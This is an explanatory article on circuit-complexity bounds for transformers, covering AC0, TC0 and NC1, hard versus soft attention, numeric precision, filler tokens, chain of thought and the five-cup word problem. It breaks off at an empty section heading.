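# Constant-depth circuit limits and what transformers can learn

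## Forward passes, circuits and longer inputs: the terms needed

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models. It takes in text and predicts what comes next in a fixed number of stages, called layers, whether the text is ten words long or a whole book. Since about 2020, theorists have used that fact to prove limits on what a single run can compute. They compare the transformer with an older and simpler object, the Boolean circuit, and conclude that a single run probably can't solve some problems that look easy once the input is long enough. The standard example is keeping track of five objects through a long series of swaps. Researchers disagree about what these theorems mean for models that people actually train, and part of the disagreement comes from confusing questions that need separate names.

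### Inside a forward pass

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. In the tasks below, each token is one symbol, such as a 0, a 1 or a bracket. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and usually adds a second vector, called the positional encoding, that depends on the token's place in the sequence. Some models omit the positional encoding, a design called NoPE.

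Each layer then takes the list of vectors, one per token, and returns a new list of the same length. Most of the interest lies in a step called attention. For a given position i, the layer calculates a score for every position j, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and forms the weighted average

yᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢₙvₙ

where the v's are transformed copies of the incoming vectors and the α's are the weights. The usual conversion, softmax, makes each weight proportional to e raised to the score. Scores of 1, 0 and 0 give weights of about 58, 21 and 21 percent. The layer adds the result to the vector already at position i, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. In language models a mask restricts each average to the current and earlier positions. After the last layer the network converts the vector at the final position into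 a prediction of the next token. One run through all the layers, producing one such prediction, is a forward pass.

This kind of averaging is called soft attention. Many proofs instead use hard attention, which puts all the weight on a single position with the highest score. The difference matters because an average can be used to count. If the input is a string of n bits and all the scores are equal, each weight is 1/n and the average of the bits is the fraction of ones. Comparing that fraction with one half shows whether ones are in the majority.

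Doubling the length of the input doubles the number of vectors in every layer and roughly quadruples the number of attention scores, but it adds no layers. A model with 48 layers applies the same 48 to a sentence or a novel. The additional work happens in parallel, so the computation gets wider but not deeper. By contrast, a program that reads a string symbol by symbol and updates a running total takes one more sequential step for every extra symbol. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) give this parallel, fixed-depth design as the main reason why circuits suit transformers better than the grammars and automata of classical language theory.

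### Circuits, and what depth buys

A Boolean circuit is a wiring diagram without loops. Bits enter, each gate computes a simple function of the bits on its incoming wires, and one bit comes out. The circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through on its way from an input bit to the final answer, which is also the time the circuit would need if every gate worked as soon as its inputs arrived.

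Here is a circuit for the majority of three bits:

(x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₁ AND x₃) OR (x₂ AND x₃)

It has four gates (three ANDs and an OR that takes all three results) and a depth of two. The same plan works at depth two for any odd number of bits, with one AND for each smallest possible winning group, but the size grows quickly. This plan needs ten AND gates for five bits and about 2 × 10²⁹ for 101 bits. Every function of n bits has a very shallow circuit if size is unlimited, because each accepted string can have its own AND gate, with an OR joining the results. A limit on depth therefore restricts what circuits can compute only if size is limited too. The usual limit, called polynomial size, is that size may grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

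A circuit also has a fixed number of input wires, so no single circuit handles strings of every length. A circuit family is a sequence of circuits, one for each input length, that together compute a function on inputs of every length. This definition allows a family of tiny circuits to solve problems that no algorithm can. For example, no algorithm can decide for every n whether the nth computer program ever halts, with n given as a string of n ones. Yet for each n the answer is a single bit, and a trivial circuit can output that bit. Uniformity rules out such families by requiring that a simple procedure can generate the circuit for each length. In the strictest version in common use, a machine must be able to determine details such as the type of gate 17, or whether gate 17 feeds gate 40, in time proportional to the logarithm of n. Uniform families are the natural comparison for a transformer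 that uses one set of weights for inputs of all lengths.

Three classes of problems come up throughout.

- AC0 holds the problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve, where AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs.
- TC0 is AC0 with majority gates added. A majority gate outputs 1 when at least half of its inputs are 1, which lets the circuit count.
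- NC1 holds the problems that polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth that grows as the logarithm of the input length.

Parity, the question of whether a string has an even or odd number of ones, shows how they differ. For two bits a circuit is easy:

(x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂)

This block outputs 1 when exactly one of its two input bits is 1. For a longer string, the circuit applies the same block to neighbouring pairs, then to pairs of the results, and so on until one bit remains. Eight bits take three rounds and 1,024 bits take ten. The depth grows with the logarithm of the length, so parity is in NC1.

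Majority gates remove the need for rounds. A majority gate with some inputs fixed to 0 or 1 can test whether a string has at least k ones, for any k. The number of ones is odd if it is exactly 1, 3, 5 and so on, and "exactly 3" means "at least 3 and not at least 4". One layer of majority gates, one of NOTs, one of ANDs and a final OR therefore compute parity for any input length n. This circuit has depth four and roughly 2n gates, so parity is in TC0 as well.

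Parity is not in AC0. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved this in the 1980s using random restriction, which fixes most of the input bits at random. Large AND and OR gates then tend to become constant, because a single 0 settles an AND and a single 1 settles an OR. After enough of these restrictions, a shallow circuit depends on few, if any, of the bits that remain free, while parity still depends on all of them. Majority is also outside AC0, so AC0 is provably strictly smaller than TC0.

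TC0 lies inside NC1, because a logarithmic-depth circuit of two-input gates can replace each majority gate, and stacking a constant number of such circuits keeps the depth logarithmic. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 also contains problems outside TC0, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a weaker question as open too, namely whether TC0 equals the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), judged that November's proof of an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP offers no technique for separating traditional classes like these.

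### Six tasks on short strings

The same few problems recur in the theorems and experiments. In their 2024 survey, *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, Strobl, Merrill and colleagues use most of them to mark the boundaries between classes.

| Task | Small example | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 0111 + 0001 = 1000 | AC0 |
| Majority | 10110: yes, three ones of five | TC0, provably outside AC0 |
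| Parity | 10110: odd | TC0, provably outside AC0 |
| Balanced brackets (Dyck languages) | ([ ]) is balanced, ([ ) ] is not | TC0, provably outside AC0 |
| Word problem for five objects | the net effect of a list of shuffles | NC1, outside TC0 if the two classes differ |
| Graph reachability | links a–b, b–c, d–e: a reaches c but not e | outside TC0 if NC1 falls short of logarithmic space |

A circuit can add two binary numbers without computing the carries one by one, even when a carry runs the whole length of the number, as it does in the example. A carry reaches a given column exactly when some column to its right has two 1s and every column in between has at least one 1. AND and OR gates can check all the candidate columns at once.

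Brackets of a single type can be checked by counting. Reading from left to right, closing brackets must never outnumber opening ones, and the totals must be equal at the end. With several types, a circuit can count to find the nesting depth at each position, then check that each closing bracket matches the nearest earlier opening bracket at the same depth. Capping the nesting depth makes the task easy enough for AC0.

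The word problem asks for the product of a sequence of group elements. Informally, each element can be pictured as an instruction that rearranges a row of five cups, and the problem is to find where every cup ends up after a long list of instructions. Theorists often use a version that asks only whether every cup is back where it started. A simple machine with 120 states, one for each arrangement of the cups, solves either version by reading the list once. Parity is the same problem with two cups, where a 1 means "swap" and a 0 means "leave alone". Counting the swaps is enough for parity because their order makes no difference, but with five cups order matters and counting no longer gives the answer. Barrington proved in 1989 that the five-object problem is complete for NC1, meaning that an AC0 circuit can translate any problem in NC1 into it. If TC0 contained this problem, TC0 and NC1 would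 be the same class. Strobl and colleagues point out that ordinary language has a somewhat similar structure, as in "the child of the enemy of Ann", where each phrase leads from one person to another.

Graph reachability is the problem of deciding whether a route connects two points in a network, given the list of links. When the links are two-way, the problem is complete for logarithmic space, the class of problems a machine can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length. That class contains uniform NC1, but nobody has proved that it is larger.

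So the last two tasks are only conditionally hard for constant-depth circuits. Unconditional results exist for much harder problems. Allender proved in 1999 that uniform TC0 does not contain the permanent of a matrix, a sum over all the ways of picking one entry from each row and column.

### Expressible, learnable, and correct at greater lengths

A task is expressible if some setting of a transformer's weights computes it at every input length. The circuit theorems are about expressibility. When they show that a task is not expressible, no training method or amount of data can make the transformer compute it at every length, because the result covers every possible setting of the weights. But the result guarantees only that each setting fails on some input, and it may not specify how long that input is. If input length is capped, there are only finitely many strings, and Strobl and colleagues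 note that many of the distinctions between classes then vanish.

A task is learnable if training on finite data finds weights that perform it. Expressibility is necessary for this but not sufficient, and parity is the clearest example. Bhattamishra and colleagues found in 2020 that ordinary training failed to teach transformers parity, even on strings of 2 to 50 bits. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak constructed a transformer that recognizes parity, using a positional encoding chosen for the purpose, so suitable weights exist at least for that design.

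Length generalization means staying correct on inputs longer than any seen in training. High accuracy within the training range does not establish it, since a model may have learned a shortcut, a procedure that gives right answers on the training distribution without computing the task in general. Experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that a task's circuit class is not enough to explain length generalization. Transformers without positional encodings learned balanced brackets of one type almost perfectly and continued to work on longer inputs. Capping the nesting depth makes the task easier by the circuit measure, but models with standard positional encodings generalized poorly on the capped version when the cap was above one. The two sets of models differed in their encodings as well as in the task, so the comparison is not clean.

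### Chain of thought

Everything so far concerns a single forward pass. Language models normally run many, since each predicted token is added to the input for the next prediction. Chain of thought uses this loop for intermediate work, with the model generating tokens before its answer that become part of its input. If F(w) is the token that the model produces from the string w, the model extends w to w·F(w), applies F to the longer string, and repeats this for as many steps as it is allowed.

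Parity shows what the loop adds. Given 1011, a model can write the running parity after each bit: 1, 1, 0, 1. Each new token depends only on the previous token and one input bit, so a forward pass can compute it easily, and the last token is the answer. The written tokens store the running parity, as a variable would in a step-by-step program. Depth is also no longer constant, because a model with L layers that writes t tokens can pass information through up to L × t layers in sequence. How much this helps depends on how t grows with input length, so theorists measure the number of intermediate tokens as a resource, like the size and depth of a circuit.

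These distinctions lead to four views of what the circuit theorems mean for trained models. The first is that depth limits transformers, which fail at tasks like the five-cup problem because no setting of their weights solves such tasks at every length. The second is that training is the limit, because models also fail at tasks, such as parity, for which suitable weights exist. The third is that chain of thought removes the depth limit, because a model that writes out its steps is no longer confined to a fixed number of layers. The fourth is that limits at unbounded length matter little in practice, because every real model works on inputs of bounded length, where a large enough network may do well enough.

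## Why one forward pass fits in a constant-depth circuit

The four views differ on trained models, but they share a set of theorems. The main theorem concerns transformers with a fixed number of layers and log precision, meaning that the number of bits used to store each value is proportional to the logarithm of the input length n. A uniform TC0 circuit family can compute anything that such a transformer computes in one forward pass. The proof is mostly routine, because each step inside a layer needs only a few levels of gates and the number of layers doesn't change with the input. Theorists reached this result in stages, and the earlier stages show how much depends on the type of attention and the number of bits.

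### Hard attention stays inside AC0

The earliest limits concern hard attention, which picks out a single position. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that no hard-attention transformer computes parity. The proof is based on the idea of the restriction argument that puts parity outside AC0, but Hahn needed a new way to find the restriction because the circuit proofs don't seem to carry over to networks that use real numbers internally.

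An opponent who knows all the weights can fix a small share of the input symbols, choosing ones that get the highest attention scores. The heads of the first layer then attend to those positions, and each vector the layer outputs depends on only a bounded number of the symbols still free. The opponent repeats this for each later layer, until the final output depends on at most c free symbols, where c does not grow with the input length n. This can leave 99 percent of a long input free. Flipping any free bit changes the parity, but flipping one outside those c symbols leaves the output unchanged, so the transformer does no better than chance on these strings.

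The same argument rules out recognizing balanced brackets, even of a single type. It does not rule out checking that a string consists only of ones, which a single head can do by looking for a 0 and rejecting the string if it finds one. If an opponent fixes even one symbol to 0, the string must be rejected whatever the other symbols are, so the transformer can ignore them and still be correct.

Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, proved the same impossibility by a different method, the one that later proofs built on. They showed that every hard-attention transformer can be converted into an AC0 circuit family. AC0 does not contain parity, majority or balanced brackets, so hard-attention transformers cannot recognize them.

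The conversion depends on how many bits of information each position can hold. Before the first layer, the vector at position i can reflect only the symbol there, the number i and the length n, which together take about 2 log₂ n bits plus a few for the symbol. A hard-attention head copies one existing vector, so after a layer with H heads, a position holds at most its earlier information plus H copied vectors, or H + 1 times as many bits. After k layers, the factor is at most (H + 1)ᵏ. This is enormous for a deep model but does not depend on n, so the information at each position stays proportional to log n.

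The circuit with one AND gate per input pattern can compute any function, but for b bits it needs up to 2ᵇ of those gates. If b is c log₂ n for a constant c, then 2ᵇ is nᶜ, which is a polynomial. For an input of 1,024 tokens, for example, a function of 20 bits has 1,048,576 patterns, which is n². So every function of c log₂ n bits, whatever its structure, has a polynomial-size circuit of depth three, with one level each of NOT, AND and OR gates.

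Given this lookup circuit, the rest of a hard-attention layer is easy to build. The circuit looks up all the scores in parallel and compares every pair. An AND gate for each position checks whether its score is at least as high as all the others, a few more gates pick the leftmost position that passes, and the last two levels pass on its vector. In Hao and colleagues' construction, this comes to about eleven levels of gates per layer.

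### Averaging lets a transformer count

Real attention heads can spread their weight across positions, which is enough to break the AC0 bound. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, studied saturated attention (also called averaging hard attention), which divides the weight equally among all positions that tie for the highest score. One layer with one such head can compute majority by averaging the bits. The researchers also trained one-layer transformers on majority, using strings that averaged about 50 symbols. The models learned the task and generalized to strings averaging up to 250 symbols, and those without positional encodings did best. The AC0 bound therefore applies to hard attention but doesn't describe transformers in practice.

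The bit count also has to be redone for saturated attention. A head that copies one vector has at most n to choose from, but a head that averages over a subset of positions has exponentially many subsets to choose from. Merrill and colleagues got around this by restricting the numbers to floats, fractions whose denominator is a power of two. The largest denominator present serves as a common denominator, so the sum of n floats needs only about log₂ n bits more than a constant multiple of the bits in each. This keeps the vectors small enough for lookup circuits to handle every step except the sum, which takes in n vectors at once and has too many possible inputs for a lookup. Adding n numbers can be done by counting, and a circuit with majority gates can do that in constant depth. Saturated transformers with floats are therefore in TC0.

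### Soft attention, step by step

Ordinary attention uses softmax, whose exponentials can turn a short number into a very long one. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) handles this by assuming log precision. For an input of length n, every vector in the model fits in c log₂ n bits for some constant c, and every function inside the network works within memory of that size. Writing down a position in the input takes log₂ n bits, so this is roughly the least precision that lets one vector point to another.

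The following steps are all that one layer must compute at position *i*, where *a* is the depth of a circuit that adds *n* numbers.

| Step | What it takes in | Method | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each position j and raise e to the score | vectors i and j | lookup | 3 |
| Add up the n results | n numbers | majority gates | a |
| Divide each result by the total and multiply by vector j | two numbers and a vector | lookup | 3 |
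| Add up the n weighted vectors | n vectors | majority gates | a |
| Apply the feed-forward network | head outputs and the old vector i | lookup | 3 |

Each attention score depends on two short vectors, so the circuit stores the exponential of the score for every possible pair instead of computing it. It handles division and the feed-forward network the same way, including the normalization and residual connection that usually accompany the network. The circuit does all of this for every position and head in parallel, which adds gates but no depth.

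Only the two sums need majority gates. A float is a short whole number with an exponent that shifts it left or right. The exponent has about (c/2) log₂ n bits, so the largest shift is a polynomial number of places. The circuit can therefore write each float as a long whole number. It then adds all n numbers exactly, using majority gates to count the ones in every column at the same time, and rounds the total back to a short float. Theorists had known for decades that constant depth is enough for this kind of addition.

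One layer thus takes depth 9 + 2a. The initial step, which turns tokens and positions into vectors, takes one more lookup, so a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth

3 + (9 + 2a)L

For a model with 48 layers, the circuit depth is 435 + 96a, whether the input has ten tokens or a million. The depth does not depend on input length, which is the theorem's claim.

The size of a model's vectors affects the size of the circuit. Suppose that each vector consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in all, and that the input is also 65,536 tokens long. Then log₂ n is 16, the constant c is 4,096, and a lookup on two vectors needs n to the power 8,192 gates. This is polynomial in n but far too large to be practical. The construction shows only that depth need not grow with n, and doesn't show how large an efficient circuit would be.

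Merrill and Sabharwal also had to show that the circuit family is uniform. They described a machine that prints the whole circuit while storing little more than its current layer and position, so it needs only logarithmic memory. Strobl and colleagues recount that they later strengthened this result to the strictest common form of uniformity. Lena Strobl's *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (2023) gives a uniform version for saturated attention by replacing only the softmax part of the circuit.

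Transformers are quick to train because each layer processes all positions in parallel, and TC0 models highly parallel computation. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any equally parallel architecture might therefore have similar limits. The theorem itself covers only a single forward pass.

### Would more precise arithmetic escape the limit?

This proof assumes log precision, but the bound also holds at much higher precision. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, showed that a soft-attention transformer's computation still fits in uniform TC0 when its numbers have n bits each, or n², or any other polynomial number.

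Lookup circuits are useless at this precision, because a table for n-bit numbers has 2ⁿ entries. Chiang had to build the arithmetic instead, relying on an important result from 2002 by Hesse, Allender and Barrington: constant-depth threshold circuits can multiply n numbers together, and can also divide. To compute e³, for instance, the circuit first takes out powers of two. Since 3 is 4 times the natural logarithm of 2 plus about 0.2274, e³ equals 2⁴ times e raised to 0.2274. The familiar series

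1 + r + r²/2 + r³/6 + …

with r = 0.2274 gives about 1.2553, and multiplying by 16 gives 20.085. Every term in the series is a product of known numbers, so the circuit computes all the terms in parallel and adds them up. The number of terms grows with the precision required, but the depth does not.

Addition also requires a new method, because exponents this large would shift some numbers by exponentially many places. Chiang sorts the numbers into blocks of similar magnitude and adds up each block exactly. The blocks are so far apart that the rounded answer depends only on the block with the largest total, unless that total falls exactly halfway between two representable numbers. In that case, the sign of the next block's total determines which way to round.

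Chiang needed no rounding for saturated attention. If the weights are fractions and the model has no layer normalization (a step that rescales each vector), every value in an L-layer transformer is an exact fraction, at most about nᴸ times as long in bits as the positional encodings. Uniform TC0 can handle fractions of that length.

For soft attention computed with exact real numbers, Chiang's result depends on the margin, the distance between the transformer's output and the threshold that separates yes from no. The task is still in uniform TC0 if the margin shrinks with the input length n as fast as 2 to the power −n or −n², or minus any other fixed polynomial in n. The result doesn't cover transformers whose margins shrink faster than every such bound, but these probably couldn't be run in practice.

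Margins matter especially for parity. Hahn proved that in a given soft-attention transformer whose internal functions are smooth, changing one input symbol other than the last moves the final vector by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, because attention averages over n positions. Since flipping one bit turns an even string into an odd one, the outputs for "even" and "odd" must get closer as strings get longer. Some weights do compute parity, but they have to separate the two cases by an ever smaller difference. Hahn could not rule out parity for soft attention as he had for hard attention. He also noted that a full impossibility result for soft attention on a harder task, evaluating logical formulas, would settle the old question of whether TC0 and NC1 differ, so the strongest claims about what soft attention cannot do are conditional.

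### How precision moves the ceiling

Stronger or weaker assumptions about arithmetic give quite different upper bounds on what a forward pass can compute, and papers that appear to contradict each other often just use different assumptions.

| Attention | Arithmetic | Ceiling for one forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | any | AC0 |
| Soft | constant precision, rounding after every addition | AC0 |
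| Soft | constant precision, rounding once after the whole sum | a logic strictly inside uniform TC0 |
| Soft | log precision, or any polynomial number of bits | uniform TC0 |
| Saturated | exact fractions, ordinary feed-forward networks | uniform TC0 |
| Saturated | exact fractions, arbitrary internal functions | no limit |

The absence of any limit in the bottom row comes from a construction by Merrill and colleagues. They assign each position a prime number, so that positions 1 to 4 get 2, 3, 5 and 7. A token that is 1 contributes the fraction one over its prime, and a token that is 0 contributes nothing. For the string 1011, a single attention head adds up

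1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 = 59/70

The denominator, 70, is 2 × 5 × 7, so the ones are at positions 1, 3 and 4. One number now encodes the entire input. If the next step can apply any function to that number, it can answer any yes-or-no question about the string, including questions that no algorithm can decide.

The researchers offered this result as a warning about unrealistic models of transformers. Chiang's theorem shows that saturated attention stays inside TC0 even with exact fractions, so the extra power also requires an all-powerful internal function. The fractions deliver the whole input to a single place where that function can use it. A real feed-forward network does only a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it can't act as such a function. The 2019 proof by Pérez and colleagues that transformers can simulate any computer also assumes unlimited precision, but it lets the transformer produce an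 unlimited number of output tokens, so it isn't about a single forward pass.

Now suppose instead that each number has a fixed number of bits, however long the input is. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) follows earlier work by Li and colleagues in using arithmetic of this kind, which rounds after every addition and clamps any value that grows too large. With three bits before the binary point and three after, the possible values go up in steps of 0.125 and stop at 7.875. Suppose a head gives all positions equal scores on a long input. The total in the softmax denominator stops at 7.875, so each weight rounds to 0.125. The head then adds 0.125 for every 1 in the string and reaches the maximum after 63 of them, so its output is the same for 63 ones as for 63,000. More bits would raise the cut-off, but no fixed number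 of bits removes it. AC0 circuits can already count up to a fixed cut-off, so transformers with this arithmetic compute nothing outside AC0.

If the head instead adds everything exactly and rounds only the final result, the AC0 argument no longer applies. Chiang, Cholak and Pillay assumed this kind of addition in a 2023 paper on fixed-precision transformers and got a different upper bound, a logic that can count positions, add and take remainders. "Constant precision" can therefore mean different models, depending on when the rounding happens. To avoid this problem, Chiang proposed bounding the error of the final output.

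Even hard attention needs some precision. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) describes a hard-attention network with D + 1 layers that checks brackets nested at most D deep. It also proves that no hard-attention network can do this for D = 2 if its precision grows more slowly than log n.

Deployed models have fixed precision, so under the formal definitions they belong in the weaker classes. Merrill and Sabharwal still consider log precision the better way to model them, and they are probably right for the context lengths they considered. Their example, GPT-3, read at most 2,048 tokens, and log₂ 2,048 is 11, fewer than the 16 or 32 bits in each of its numbers.

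### A ceiling, not a description

All of these proofs turn a transformer into a circuit, and none turns an arbitrary TC0 circuit into a transformer. So if a task is in TC0, that means only that the theorem does not rule it out.

For fixed precision, the TC0 upper bound is definitely too high. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) recounts in detail a theorem of Chiang, Cholak and Pillay about transformers without a mask whose positional encodings are sine waves of rational frequency. The theorem bounds these transformers by a logic strictly less expressive than uniform TC0, so TC0 contains tasks that no transformer of this type can perform. The theorem doesn't extend to log precision, where a similar gap is only a conjecture.

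There is a good reason to believe the conjecture. TC0 allows circuits of any polynomial size, so a problem whose smallest constant-depth circuits have about n⁵⁰ gates is still in TC0. But a transformer with L layers computes about n² scores per head in each layer, and its design fixes the polynomial that bounds its total work. It seems unlikely that work bounded by a fixed polynomial could solve problems that need arbitrarily large polynomials.

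Merrill and Sabharwal proved a partial converse in 2022. They constructed a transformer with 2d layers that can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d, as long as the input includes a description of the circuit. So the layers can do everything that TC0 gates do. An ordinary input lacks both the description and the working space that a long description's extra tokens provide.

### Filler tokens close the gap

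Those extra tokens can be identical blank symbols, such as dots, placed after the input. Researchers call them padding, filler or pause tokens. Unlike the steps in a chain of thought, they are all known in advance, so one forward pass can process them together with the input. They carry no information, but each one gets its own vector in every layer, and the model can use these vectors as scratch space.

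Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that saturated-attention transformers with polynomially many filler tokens solve exactly the problems in uniform TC0. Padding is therefore enough for these transformers to reach the TC0 upper bound.

The proof replaces circuits with logical formulas about positions in a string. Take the statement "there is a position i and a position j such that i comes before j, symbol i is a 1 and symbol j is a 0". It has two variables, so for an input of 10 symbols the transformer uses 100 filler tokens, one for each pair (i, j). Each filler computes its pair from its place in the row, using division with remainder. The filler for (3, 7) then fetches symbols 3 and 7 and records whether the condition holds. To evaluate "there is a j", the filler averages the records of all ten fillers that have i = 3. If at least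 one of them is true, the average is 1/10 or more, and otherwise it is 0, so comparing it with 1/20 gives the answer. Another layer handles i the same way.

A formula with k variables requires about nᵏ fillers and one layer for each level of nesting. "For most pairs of positions" works just like "there is", except that the comparison is with one half. Barrington, Immerman and Straubing showed in 1990 that formulas with such majority statements define exactly the languages in uniform TC0, which completes the proof.

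London and Kanade build the circuit more literally, reserving one filler token for every gate and one for every wire. The positional encodings record which wire connects to which gate. Two transformer layers simulate one level of gates. In the first, each wire token copies the value at its source. In the second, each gate token adds up the values on its incoming wires, and the feed-forward network compares the total with a threshold. With log precision, this yields all of TC0. With constant precision and vectors whose width grows as log n, which keeps positions distinguishable, it yields exactly AC0.

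London and Kanade also proved that constant-precision transformers need the fillers to compute all of AC0 when their weights may differ arbitrarily from one input length to another. Without fillers, such a transformer corresponds to circuits of some fixed polynomial size, and for any given polynomial, AC0 contains functions that need more gates than it allows. When a simple procedure has to generate the weights, the known separation is weaker. It applies to one depth at a time, and it compares transformers without filler tokens to those with more than polynomially many. Fillers also helped in their small-scale experiments, where two-layer models with a causal mask learned parity with pause tokens and seemed unable to learn it without them.

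These exact results depend less on modeling choices than the earlier ceilings did. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) examined those choices systematically in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* and found that most of them stop mattering with padding. Soft and saturated attention are equally expressive, and so are narrow and wide vectors, provided that each token has at least on the order of log n bits in total. Precision beyond log n adds nothing. However, constant precision gives AC0 while growing precision gives TC0, and no polynomial increase in width makes up for the difference, because attention sums each coordinate separately and no coordinate has enough precision to count.

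Depth is the other choice that still matters. If the model runs a block of its layers about log n times for an input of length n, the depth of the matching circuits also grows logarithmically, and the TC0 limit no longer applies. Ordinary transformers do not repeat layers this way.

Svete and colleagues gave the conjecture about unpadded models its precise form. They expect that transformers without filler, and with about log n bits per token, cannot compute everything in AC0 if precision is constant, or everything in TC0 if precision grows. They include a caveat because nobody has proved that larger polynomial sizes always let uniform circuits compute more functions. If they don't, the intuition about fixed amounts of work would fail.

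A trained model has a single set of weights for inputs of every length, but not all of these results assume this. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 theorem concerns a single set of weights, but with saturated attention. The results for soft attention allow a different transformer at each length, as long as a machine with logarithmic memory can generate its weights. A single set of weights is harder to handle with soft attention because softmax never gives any position a weight of exactly zero. A model can imitate saturated attention by making its scores very far apart, but a gap that is large enough for 1,000 tokens may be too small for 1,000,000, since the small leftover weights add up. Svete and colleagues leave open whether one fixed soft-attention transformer can do everything that a fixed saturated one can, even with padding.

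## The view that fixed depth marks what transformers cannot learn

The view that depth is the limit starts from the circuit theorem, which applies to any weights training finds. Because the transformer is designed to compute in parallel, a forward pass cannot carry out long chains of steps in which each depends on the last. Merrill and Sabharwal call this the parallelism tradeoff and describe it as a potentially fundamental weakness of improving language models by scaling them up. They also mention a more hopeful possibility, for which they had no evidence, that a narrower range of possible computations might make learning easier.

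The usual example of such a chain is the five-cup problem.

### Following five cups

Suppose that cups A to E stand in places 1 to 5 and someone swaps them four times.

| Instruction | Row of cups afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap places 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Swap places 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| Swap places 3 and 5 | B C E D A |
| Swap places 1 and 2 | C B E D A |

Reversing the first two instructions changes the row after two steps from B C A D E to C A B D E. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses such shuffles as a simple model for harder kinds of tracking, such as following a story or evaluating a program.

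Merging the swaps in pairs is faster than updating the row after each one. The first two swaps amount to a single rearrangement, in which place 1 takes the cup from place 2, place 2 takes the cup from place 3, and place 3 takes the cup from place 1. The last two swaps can be merged in the same way. A circuit can repeat this round by round, just as it can merge bits to compute parity. Each merger has only 120 × 120 possible cases, so a small fixed circuit can do it, which puts the problem in NC1. Nobody knows whether majority gates could do the same job in a fixed number of rounds.

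### Why shuffling is harder than adding

Barrington's theorem gives a reason to doubt this view. He showed that shuffles of five cups can simulate any circuit of logarithmic depth. The proof turns the circuit into a list of instructions such as "if input bit 7 is 1, make this shuffle, and otherwise do nothing". At the end, the cups are back where they started if the circuit outputs 0, and have moved around a particular cycle through all five places if it outputs 1.

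The clever part is the AND gate. Let P and Q be two such cycles:

P: 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 1

Q: 1 → 3 → 5 → 4 → 2 → 1

Now suppose we do P, then Q, then undo P and then undo Q. The cup in place 1 moves to place 2, back to 1, then to 5, and ends in place 3. Together, the cups move 1 → 3 → 2 → 5 → 4 → 1, which is again a cycle through all five places. If either P or Q never happens, the other cancels with its own reversal, and every cup ends where it started. The cups are therefore displaced only when both P and Q occur, just as an AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. A NOT gate takes one extra cycle in the reverse direction at the end, and AND and NOT together can make OR.

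Renumbering the places turns any five-place cycle into any other, so the result of one gate can serve as P or Q in the next. An AND gate uses the lists for P and Q twice each, once forwards and once in reverse. The list therefore grows at most fourfold with each level, so a circuit of depth d needs at most 4ᵈ instructions. If d is 2 log₂ n, this is n⁴, which is polynomial in n. A constant-depth circuit family that could follow five cups could therefore also solve every other problem in NC1.

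Theorists often restrict the cup problem to the rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. These form a group called A5, which has 60 elements, so a machine with 60 states can solve the problem by reading the input once. A machine with 60 states can also add numbers modulo 60 in one reading, but in that task the order of the numbers doesn't affect the result. Moving a minute hand forward by p minutes, forward by q, back by p and back by q always returns it to where it started, so this way of building an AND gate fails. A TC0 circuit can add all the numbers and take the remainder.

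Three cups are also easier than five, even though order matters for them. Every rearrangement of three cups in a ring is a rotation, possibly combined with a flip, and each flip reverses the direction in which later rotations count. A circuit can count the flips before each instruction to find each rotation's direction, then add the rotations with the right signs. Four cups need one more round of counting. With five cups, P and Q combine into another cycle of the same type, so the construction can be repeated forever, and no fixed number of counting rounds is known to be enough.

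### Formulas, networks and rules

Buss proved in 1987 that evaluating a logical formula is also complete for NC1. In ((1 AND 0) OR (NOT 0)) AND 1, the inner brackets give 0 and 1, the OR gives 1, and the whole formula is true. A long formula can have many layers of nesting. Since both tasks are complete for NC1, constant-depth circuits can do both or neither.

Other tasks are complete for larger classes, and they are beyond a forward pass on weaker assumptions.

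| Task | Complete for | A fixed transformer cannot do it at every length if |
|---|---|---|
| Following five cups, or evaluating a formula | NC1 | TC0 is smaller than NC1 |
| Finding whether a route exists over two-way links | logarithmic space | TC0 is smaller than logarithmic space |
| Finding whether a set of simple if-then rules is consistent | polynomial time | TC0 is smaller than polynomial time |

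Each class contains the one above it, so a proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 would establish all three conditions. Even if TC0 = NC1, the other two could still hold. Merrill and Sabharwal give the third task as an example, along with deciding whether a grammar generates a given sentence when the grammar is part of the input.

Researchers sometimes extend the argument to tasks it does not cover. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists multi-digit addition among the tasks that constant depth rules out. But addition is in AC0, so if transformers fail at it, the circuit theorem does not explain why.

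### What follows if TC0 and NC1 differ

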